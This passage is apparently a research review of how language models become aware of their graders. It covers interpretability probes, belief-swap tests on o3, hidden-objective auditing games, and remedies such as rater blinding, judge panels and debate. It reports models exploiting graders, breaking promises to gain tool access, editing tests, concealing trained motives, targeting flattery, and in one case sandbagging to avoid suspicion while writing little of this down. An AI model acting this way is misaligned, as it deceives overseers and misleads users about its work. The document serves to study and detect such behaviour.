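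This check also distinguished nominal awareness, in which the model registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret the model's actions. Exploitative awareness is closer to theory of mind because it requires predicting how the grader will judge.

Most of the awareness was nominal, and very little of either kind appeared in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had already sorted its programming tasks by how easily a model could exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. So the model thought about graders mainly where its reward depended on another model's judgement of its behaviour.

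Because an autoencoder's output can be made up, the researchers looked for the same pattern with probes like the one built to catch sleeper agents. They contrasted a short prompt saying that an assistant was writing code with versions that added, for example, that a language model would grade the code's style. Activity in the high-risk tasks pointed further in the direction associated with grading, and further still in attempts that the autoencoder had flagged. A sparse autoencoder, the third tool, failed to measure grader awareness, perhaps because the idea was too complex for it.

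Awareness became more common in the high-risk tasks as training went on, and nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the chain of thought, looking for references to instructions that didn't exist, also found more cases over time, but it flagged far fewer attempts than the autoencoders did. If the autoencoders' counts were accurate, an auditor relying on written reasoning would have noticed the trend but seriously underestimated how common the awareness was.

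### What happened when researchers suppressed it

A model might represent its grader without doing anything about it. To find out whether the awareness mattered, Anthropic weakened the directions associated with grading while the model worked, and counted three habits in the text it wrote for users:

- It flagged minor decisions as judgement calls.
- It drew attention to its own good conduct.
- It declared that it was following the user's instructions.

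All three became less common. The model's reward for behaviour also fell, most of all when researchers suppressed the direction for a style that exploits a language-model judge. The programs themselves stayed much the same, and suppressing awareness didn't produce any serious misbehaviour.

This comes close to a direct observation of rater-pleasing. A representation of a grader inside the model made it add remarks that raised its score. Anthropic doubts that these remarks are desirable. But the effects were mostly stylistic, and anybody reading the answers could have noticed the model praising its own honesty, though not that this was connected with a grader.

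The targeting was also coarse. The model's awareness varied with the type of task, but the study didn't test whether the remarks varied with the grader or the user. A model that adds the same phrases for everyone may only have learned a habit that was once rewarded. One could check by telling the model that a particular reader finds such phrases irritating. It should drop them if it is trying to win that reader's approval, but would keep using them if they are only a habit. Some users have found the phrases very hard to get rid of, even when the model can explain exactly why they are annoying.

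Another experiment supports the idea that habit plays a part. Anthropic found little grader awareness when Mythos 5 did real programming work inside the company, so it made some training prompts more like that work, with more realistic user messages and parts of the software that the model uses in practice. The three habits became less common and the model earned less reward, but grader awareness fell only modestly. If awareness alone drove the habits, it should have fallen further, so other features of the training prompts apparently triggered them too.

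This difference between training and real use could mislead a developer. Suppose raters want a model to admit uncertainty, and training rewards it for doing so. If the model does this mainly when a prompt looks like a graded task, the developer will see better behaviour in training than users get. Anthropic saw a mild version of this in habits that hardly matter. It didn't test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit graders in general, which would require strengthening that awareness and checking whether cheating increases.

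### Later models

By September 2026, models' written reasoning often showed awareness of a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in most of the longer programming tasks throughout its reinforcement learning, at a roughly constant rate. The count excluded tasks whose prompts told the model about a grader.

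That differs from Mythos 5, whose grader awareness grew, but the Mythos 5 study relied mainly on activations, while the later one used only what the model wrote. Mythos 5.1 may also have formed the habit of considering graders before this stage began. On a matched set of programming tasks, chosen because they produced a lot of grader awareness, Claude Opus 5 mentioned graders about as often as Mythos 5.1. In training tasks meant to teach good behaviour, Mythos 5.1's rate of grader awareness was around 5%. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying in those tasks, because a model that recognises an alignment grader may behave well to please the grader.

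Mythos 5.1 often thought about graders but rarely cheated successfully. On a large family of programming tasks, an automated check detected rewarded cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of attempts by earlier Claude models and in about 0.06% of attempts by Mythos 5.1. The model still tried to get answers or hidden tests in roughly a fifth of attempts on tasks also given to other recent models, so the low figure doesn't show that it had stopped looking for shortcuts. Even so, how often a model mentions its grader is clearly a poor measure of how often it deceives one.

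In the next model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's researchers studied a related belief, that the model is being tested. They looked inside the model during simulated scenarios for signs that this belief had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the researchers found such signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the belief changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take the scenario less seriously.

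A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

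peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment. The model may also have taken the sentence as a hint to behave well, which doesn't require much insight into the tester. Still, an auditor who announced the test would have found about a fifth as much cheating as one who didn't.

Across the wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5. At first, peralice suspected that the automated grader had wrongly flagged some honest attempts, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. On closer inspection, the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

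## Tests built to expose hidden approval-seeking

Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. An auditor who sees a model behave well therefore can't be sure whether it is honest or has guessed that the auditor rewards honesty. Some researchers have built tests to separate these explanations. Others have trained models with hidden motives to see whether anyone could find them.

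### Why good behaviour isn't enough

Suppose a programming assistant can't finish a task, and its grader gives a high score for admitting this. An honest model and a model that aims only for a high score will both admit it. They behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty, so adding more of these tasks won't distinguish them. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something else and the score-seeking model detects this.

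A reward-seeking model can reveal itself by guessing wrong about what its grader wants. With better theory of mind, it would make fewer of these mistakes and look more like an honest model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training against the mistakes may only teach the model more about what graders reward.

The obvious test is to say in the prompt that the grader and the user disagree, for example that they prefer different styles of code, but capable models can recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that choice. GPT-5.5 also treated such a conflict as a test and wrote its code in the user's style. An auditor would have counted both models as loyal to the user.

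### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed models' beliefs through training instead of prompting. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers generate thousands of articles, memos and other documents that treat an invented fact as true, then train a model to predict their text. The model learns the fact much as it learned others in its original training, so researchers don't have to mention it during the test.

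The test has four steps:

1. The researchers pick a harmless choice that comes up in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop.
2. They train one copy of the model on about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards comprehensions, and as many in which another authority prefers loops. The other authority is the users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.
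3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies write code for the same tasks, and the researchers count the comprehensions.

The documents describe what each authority wants but leave out how AI models respond, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour it read about. An earlier Anthropic experiment also used two opposing sets of documents, but those described Claude's own behaviour, with one set claiming that it often exploits its rewards and the other that it never does.

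The test includes a second authority because an early version failed without one. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that an EU regulation favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might assume that users like whatever graders reward. Giving the two authorities opposing preferences removes this ambiguity.

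The result is the grader gap:

gap = R(grader wants f, other wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other wants f)

Here f is the feature, such as comprehensions, and R is the share of answers that contain it. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. The model tends to follow the grader if the gap is positive and the other authority if it is negative. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored both authorities or failed to recall the documents while coding.

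A model that already uses double quotes 98% of the time has little room to use them more. The researchers therefore often measure the gap in log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), which can still change a lot when the rate R is close to 0 or 100%.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers tested four versions of o3, saved during the same training run in which the model began to reason more about graders. None had received safety training. The test required 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions.

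Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap was larger in the late version than in the early one whenever one of the two authorities was the grader. It changed much less when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. So the late version hadn't just become more responsive to anything it read. But the growth was uneven, and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank slightly.

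Højmark and colleagues then replaced the coding choices with a choice about honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. In the test, the model needs administrator rights to use a file-editing tool, but a supervisor grants them only if the model promises never to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

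| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

The documents didn't make the late version more dishonest, because it had broken the promise slightly more often before it read any. An auditor who tested only the copy that broke the promise 9% of the time would have seen a model that kept its word in the other 91% of cases. But the model did so only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, and an honest model would have kept its word in both conditions.

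On the test in which a model can falsify a log, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

### Models with known loyalties

Nobody knows for certain whose preferences o3 follows, so the researchers checked their method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one copy to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. The grader-pleasing copy had a gap of 81 points when the grader and users disagreed about comprehensions.

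On three other sets of tasks, the test gave a slightly wrong result for the user-pleasing model, which seemed to favour the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users on every set of tasks, but not always far enough. Their explanation is plausible, but it suggests the method is better at comparing two versions of a model than at determining whether a single model favours users or the grader.

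A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where they had learned to edit the automated tests that determined their reward. The average gap for comprehensions was 86 points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, it was 15 points, up from 2. Redwood had already noticed that its gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster than its Kimi model.

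The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the gpt-oss model seems to have learned something broader than a single trick. The starting figure of 33 points comes from a model that OpenAI had released to the public, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished versions of o3.

### Reasons for caution

The late version of o3 may have followed the grader partly because it rarely considered what anyone else wanted. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned what graders prefer, but almost never what users or OpenAI's leaders prefer or what EU law requires. In one published transcript, it recalled that graders like single quotes, didn't mention that the leaders like double quotes, and used single quotes. The model was responding to the grader's preference, but it may not have knowingly defied the company. Failing to consider the leaders is less likely to explain another transcript, in which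 the model recalled that they treat any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that its answer would probably be graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise.

Later versions also recalled the documents more often. Among the longest fifth of their reasoning traces on ten of the tests, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. But this check is weak, because it left at most 1.1% of the early version's answers on each of those ten tests.

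The method would fail if models realised that the documents were false. Højmark and colleagues used language models to search about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt, then read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one case in which a model wondered whether the information was a red herring. But a model could have doubts without writing them down, and the researchers aren't sure the method will work on more capable models.

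A small gap also doesn't prove that a model has good motives. Redwood Research describes a "deployment influence seeker", a model whose goal is for the company to deploy it. Such a model might follow OpenAI's leadership over the grader, which would make it look loyal.

The main limitation for the question of theory of mind is that the documents give the model its beliefs about the grader, so the experiment measures whether a model acts on such beliefs, not how well it forms them. The grader was also an automated system with fixed preferences, whereas human raters differ. A variation could address the second limitation by having one set of documents describe nurses as welcoming correction and accountants as resenting it, and the other set describe the reverse. If the two copies of the model flattered different professions, the model would be tailoring its flattery to its beliefs about raters.

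### Hiding a motive for others to find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive and challenged other researchers to discover it. They trained the model in three stages:

1. It learned from synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, for example, and answers that recommend a film.
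2. It learned to exploit most of these biases in its answers. The researchers left five out of this stage.
3. It learned not to reveal its motive. One of the invented biases was an extremely low score for admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping the secret was itself a way to please the reward models.

The finished model also exploited the biases left out of the second stage. It had only read that reward models scored these behaviors highly and had never been rewarded for them. Better information about the rater had therefore produced new kinds of rater-pleasing without further rewards. The researchers had supplied that information, though, so the model didn't need to infer it.

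Four teams who didn't know about the motive then investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the motive. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into revealing information and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable topics. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it didn't find the motive.

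Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helped. The training data was also unusually revealing, because it included documents that described the biases. If a chatbot had learned flattery from thumbs-up ratings, its training data would contain the flattering answers and the ratings but no description of the motive.

### A replica that kept its secret better

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the three stages with Llama 3.3 70B and published the resulting model so that other researchers can study it. When they varied the second stage, a model trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers learned to exploit the biases left out of training, but a model that only imitated high-scoring answers didn't. RLHF also relies on comparisons between answers, so it may be better than imitation at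 teaching a general motive.

The replica was harder to expose than the original. Marks and colleagues got the original model to reveal something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts by having it write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% by having it continue a description of an assistant that behaved strangely. Neither method worked on the replica. An automated interrogator also got almost no confessions, even when it was given the secret.

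However, the replica hid only its motive, and its odd habits remained visible. In one conversation, the interrogator said that a film recommendation seemed tacked on to an explanation of photosynthesis. Before the final stage of training, the replica replied that reward models tend to give such endings higher scores. After that stage, it called the recommendation a valuable suggestion for anyone studying the subject. An auditor would still have noticed the recommendation, but might have mistaken it for a clumsy attempt to help.

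A sparse autoencoder gave a better clue, a feature that became active when the replica exploited several quite different biases, for example by adding needless decimal places, quoting a country's population or encouraging people to vote. The feature was also active on the documents used to teach the model about the biases. The researchers already knew the motive when they found this feature, and they didn't test whether it would have helped someone who didn't know the motive. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry, so its usual meaning wouldn't have suggested rater-pleasing.

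### Flattery for one group of people

The hidden motive in the auditing game affected the model's answers to everyone, but a later benchmark, *AuditBench*, includes a model that flatters only some people. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each of several tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and succeeded if one was right.

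The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. It reliably found the models that flattered everyone, but rarely found the ones that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everybody else.

None of the tools that examine a model's internals helped with this behaviour, likely because most of them analysed the model's activity on 50 general questions in which presumably no user claimed to work at Anthropic.

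The investigator did find the behaviour with one tool, which had the model under investigation write the user's side of conversations, starting from opening prompts written by a second language model. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

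This is encouraging, because the auditor didn't have to guess the cue in advance. But both versions had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. Across all behaviours, the group of models that was hardest to audit had received the stronger kind, and on that group nine of the 12 tools did worse than conversation alone. "I work at Anthropic" is also an easy cue to spot. If a model responded to a slightly needy tone instead, the users it invented might have that tone without an investigator noticing.

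Some tools misled the investigator. One was meant to make models more honest by adjusting their activations, but the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

### Telling kinds of sycophancy apart

A model's internal activity might also show why it is agreeing with someone. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three possible modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval and giving way to avoid conflict. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model, 948 situations involving social pressure. Each prompt told the model to play a character with one of these motives or a neutral character.

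A language model that saw only the answers identified the right condition 57.8% of the time. It had five options, including a neutral condition and one designed to resist sycophancy, so guessing would have scored 20%. Approval-seeking was the easiest mode to recognise, at 72.0%, and conflict avoidance was the hardest, at 18.7%. Probes trained on the activations of the model that wrote the answers separated the modes perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

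A probe could have achieved the perfect score just by detecting the instruction, because the prompts told the model which character to play. Jain, Yost and Abdullah therefore removed the characters and wrote situations meant to bring out each mode. New probes scored 96.7% on these. But the wording of the situations also differed between modes, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may have detected patterns in the text instead of anything like a motive.

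Probes from one setting had limited accuracy in the other until a correction for an overall shift in activations between the two settings raised it to 81.7%. Removing the internal directions that characterised each mode changed the model's behaviour by less than 7%, so a direction can be a good sign of a mode without being necessary to produce it.

Developers of a working detector would also need correctly labelled examples, and nobody can label real conversations by the model's motive. The behaviour would be rarer in real conversations than in a laboratory set where every mode is equally common. If one conversation in 1,000 involves targeted flattery, and a detector catches every case but wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations, about 10 of every 11 flagged conversations will be innocent. A detector that works in one setting may also fail in another, as Wen and colleagues found with the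 probe for sleeper agents.

The relatively high score for approval-seeking may not be reassuring either, because the character was supposed to be flattering and enthusiastic, which is easy to see. A model that was good at predicting its rater's reactions would also predict when enthusiasm would look false.

### If the targeting is narrow and unspoken

The table compares what five kinds of test would probably find in a hypothetical chatbot that flatters the 2% of users who reward flattery, recognises them by a subtle cue and never writes down why.

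| Test | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Pooled benchmark | Almost nothing, because few or no prompts contain the cue |
| Swapping the user | The targeting, if the auditor varies the right cue |
| Reading the reasoning | No stated motive, though the reasoning may not fit the facts |
| Reading internal activity | Possible signs of the cue or motive, if the conversation contains the cue |
| Changing the model's beliefs | Whether the flattery depends on beliefs about raters, but not who receives it |

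Swapping the user is the most direct of these tests, but the auditor has to choose which traits to change. An auditor could try 200, from job titles to favourite colours. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 10 would appear to matter by chance. Repeating the test on those 10 with new prompts would leave about one false alarm in every two audits, so a long list is manageable. The test still fails if the cue the model responds to isn't on the list. One way to find candidates is to have the model invent its own users, as in AuditBench.

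Reading a model's reasoning works well when the model states its motive. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had obtained a task's correct answers without permission, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Doing this required predicting what an observer would infer, and a monitor could catch it only because the model wrote it down. Models often leave such reasoning out. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to satisfy a grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned about graders in only 30–32%, so at least 7% contained the action without the reasoning. Even long reasoning can be unhelpful, and OpenAI sometimes couldn't tell from o3's reasoning whether the model thought it was in a test.

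Internal readouts can reveal what a model does not write down, as they did for grader awareness in Mythos 5. They are most useful when an auditor already has a suspicious conversation to examine. Running them on every conversation would spare auditors from guessing which cue triggers the behaviour, but if the behaviour is rare, most alarms would be false.

Changing the model's beliefs is the only one of the five tests designed to distinguish an honest model from one that has worked out that honesty is rewarded. But it requires permission to retrain the model, which outside auditors rarely have unless the weights are public. It can also miss targeting that doesn't involve beliefs. For example, the chatbot that learned to encourage people with red armbands may have had no beliefs about what those people want. Retraining it on documents that say they love blunt advice might not have changed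 its answers, whereas changing the armband's colour in a single profile could have exposed the targeting.

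## Rotating raters, hiding them from the model, and adding adversarial raters

Narrow, unspoken flattery is hard to find in a finished chatbot, so a developer may prefer to stop training from rewarding it. One proposal is to hide the rater from the model (blinding). Others are to change raters often or add adversarial raters who look for faults and argue against the answer.

These remedies change different parts of the model's incentive to please raters. Hiding raters from the model removes cues about them, and rotating them makes it less useful to learn one rater's weaknesses. Adversarial raters make it more likely that whoever scores an answer knows what is wrong with it.

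### Hiding the rater

A model that can't tell raters apart can't get higher ratings by treating them differently, however good its theory of mind. In much of the training on paid annotators' ratings, the model already can't tell them apart. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so training rewards only tricks that work on average across all annotators. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, as they did for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, because their messages reveal something about them.

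Blinding the model to who is rating it can reduce flattery or spread it, depending on how many raters like being flattered. In the worked example, blinding removes the flattery when 2% of raters reward it, but when 60% do, the model starts flattering the 40% who dislike it as well.

But hiding raters from the model makes any remaining flattery easier to detect. Raters who dislike flattery will mark it down, and an auditor can find it with almost any test prompt.

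Blinding can also prevent selective lying. In the earlier example of a failed task, where 80% of raters read the log, a model that can't identify the other 20% does better by admitting the failure to everyone. But if no rater can see the log, blinding makes no difference.

### How a rater can show through

If users are the raters, deleting their profiles doesn't hide them from the model. When Williams and colleagues removed the profiles, their chatbot still learned to identify gameable users from what those users wrote, although it made more mistakes.

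If a company pays nurses to rate answers to medical questions and lawyers to rate answers to legal ones, the model can also infer the rater's profession from the topic. It may recognize an automated grader from the type of task or from a prompt written like a marking scheme. More realistic prompts may not solve this, since they reduced Claude Mythos 5's grader awareness only modestly.

A weak cue about the rater may be enough to make a mild trick worthwhile. In the worked example, outright flattery is a net gain only if more than half of the raters who share a cue are gameable. A small compliment might gain 0.5 with raters who love compliments and lose only 0.05 with everyone else, so it is a net gain if more than about 9% of raters love compliments. If only 2% of all raters love them, but 10% of those who rate poems do, a model that knows only the topic will learn to add the compliment when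 the topic is poetry.

A model can also pick up information about raters from its training text. The model in Anthropic's auditing game exploited some biases that it had encountered only as descriptions in that text. Even if a developer removes every cue from the prompts, the training text may include published research on what annotators and graders prefer. Blinding doesn't protect against a model using that research to appeal to tastes that many raters share.

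### What blinding costs

A chatbot with no information about its user can't adapt an explanation for a child or account for a penicillin allergy. Developers can avoid much of this loss by giving the chatbot the user's profile and having someone else rate the answer, because blinding only has to hide the rater.

This arrangement loses some information that only the user has, such as whether they found an explanation clear. An independent rater might also guess that an anxious user wants reassurance and reward the chatbot for giving it. But if Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's conjecture is right, this arrangement should make the chatbot agree less with users' mistaken beliefs.

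The developer could still let users rate some of their own conversations. If a gameable user rates flattery 0.5 higher than honesty and an independent rater rates it 0.5 lower, honesty earns the higher average rating once independent raters judge more than half of the gameable users' conversations. The developer doesn't need to identify those users, because reassigning more than half of all conversations at random has the same effect. But the model must not be able to tell which conversations the developer has reassigned, or it could flatter only the users who rate their own.

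The average benefit of knowing the rater may be small anyway, as it was in the study by Kirk and colleagues.

Some forms of personalisation go in the opposite direction. For example, a company could train a small add-on to the model for each user, using only that user's ratings. Williams and colleagues expect this to make targeted manipulation worse. They also warn that users could, deliberately or not, give feedback that trains a chatbot to behave harmfully only when it sees their own profile.

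### Changing raters

Rotating raters works against tricks that please some raters and annoy others. For example, one of three raters might overrate long answers, another jargon and the third praise. Each might give an honest answer 0.7, an answer with the trick it overrates 0.9 and an answer with either of the other tricks 0.5.

If the company picks a grader at random and the model can't tell which, each trick earns about 0.63 on average, which is less than honesty earns. A model that recognises the grader can use the matching trick every time and earn 0.9. A model that has to guess the grader still earns more than it would by being honest if its guesses are right more than half the time. Adding graders makes a lucky guess less likely but doesn't change that threshold.

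Rotation therefore depends on blinding. It also works better if the company mixes graders within each round of training. If one grader rates everything in March and another everything in April, the model can learn each one's weakness in turn.

Rotating graders might even make the problem worse if the model can see cues to who is grading, because it could give the model practice at inferring what its rater wants. A habit of padding answers earns reward from only one of the three graders, whereas a habit of working out who is grading and acting accordingly earns it from all three, and from new graders too. Varied training may favour reward-seeking for the same reason.

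Rotating raters is loosely analogous to rotating financial auditors. European Union rules make many listed companies change their audit firm periodically, because a firm that keeps a client for decades may become reluctant to challenge it. Researchers disagree about whether such rules improve audits, partly because a new firm knows less about the company. In training, the main danger is instead that the model learns about the rater. But a new rater, like a new audit firm, may miss a trick that an experienced one would recognise.

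When every member of a panel rates every answer, the model gains nothing by identifying one of them. The drawback is that using a panel of nine takes nine times as many ratings as using a single rater does. The model can also learn what pleases the panel as a whole, which is a serious problem if the members make the same mistakes.

### Nine judges that count as two

Most of the evidence on multiple raters comes from panels of language models. A panel is useful only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If J judges make equally large errors, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the panel is worth

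J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With ρ = 0, nine judges count as nine, and with ρ = 1 they count as one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the judges in a panel of nine language models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

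Panels made up of copies of one model do worse. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), repeated votes from the same small model had error correlations above 0.94. Using five votes instead of one raised one such model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The errors of models from different families weren't independent either, at least when all the models received the same prompt.

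Strong judges can also make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) compared all ten possible panels of three drawn from five judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Having the judges debate each other didn't help, and every version of the debate scored below its strongest judge.

These figures measure accuracy on fixed sets of answers. Training is harder on a panel because it searches for answers that the panel overrates. In Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, the search takes a simple form, in which a model writes K answers and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. If the errors follow roughly a bell curve, and the panel has no general tendency to score that prompt too high or too low, the winning answer's score will on average exceed its true quality by at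 most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises this limit by 41%. If the correlation of 0.39 also applied to numerical scores, a panel of nine would reduce the limit by about a third compared with a single judge. Nine independent judges would reduce it by two-thirds.

If all the judges share one of the remaining errors, developers can't find it by looking for answers on which the judges disagree, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Suppose four judges each give a flattering answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all four judges may overrate flattery by three points. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence of quality to tell them apart.

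A panel that disagrees may actually be safer than one that agrees, because individual errors cause disagreement but partly cancel out when averaged.

### Training against several judges

Experiments that train a model against several judges support the same conclusion. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) trained language models against ensembles, or groups of reward models. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, and worked best when their members had been pretrained separately, not just trained separately on ratings. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. But the language model still found tricks that worked on every member. Coste and colleagues had also found that ensembles often reduce this kind of exploitation.

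*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for both results. An ensemble of unbiased reward models has a guarantee against exploitation, but reward models built from the same base model may share biases, which averaging can't remove.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when language models judged answers to school maths problems. The reward rose more smoothly with several judges than with one. But after a period of real improvement, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with one judge.

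Choosing a better judge may help more than adding similar ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths with a language model as the only judge. The judge saw the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained against three judges from the same family.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Model's accuracy, before → after 150 steps |
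|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

Rewarding correct answers directly left accuracy at about 32%, so the flat result with the largest judge may be due more to the small model than to the judge. The drops in accuracy with the other two judges are better evidence about the judges. Size isn't the only factor, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely in how far the model could fool them.

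Wang's results also show that a model can learn to exploit a judge with little understanding of it. The largest judge was about 15 times the size of the model that learned to exploit it, and a model that small presumably had no detailed representation of its judge. Training reinforced whichever wrong answers the judge accepted. One accepted solution, written by a slightly larger model, got every step right except the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

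Rotation and panels fail when the raters share a weakness, even if the model lacks good theory of mind. A model that has it might find the weakness sooner. Rotation and panels also can't expose a fact that no rater can see. If one rater can't see the booking tool's error, adding eight more who can't see it either won't reveal the model's lie.

### Arguing the other side

An adversarial rater can point out a fault that the judge would have missed. In the best-known version, debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for mistakes.

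*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises early results on debate, which depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that was hidden from the judge. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge could see everything relevant, found weak effects or none. Debate therefore seems most useful when facts are hidden from the judge, which is where blinding and rotation help least, provided that the opposing debater can see those facts.

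Training the debaters can also help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after models trained by debating themselves. Judges showed no such gain when a single model trained to persuade them without an opponent, which is closer to ordinary training on ratings.

Debate can also correct people who start with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could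 easily be due to chance.

Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which still left about a third of the verdicts wrong. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Debate helped model judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. When all the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than those in a mistaken minority. The reverse was true on panels of different models.

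### Judges can be swayed by style

Debate judges have biases too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), using detective stories whose culprits were known. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common weakness in human judgement, by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies, or by emphasising information from early in the debate.

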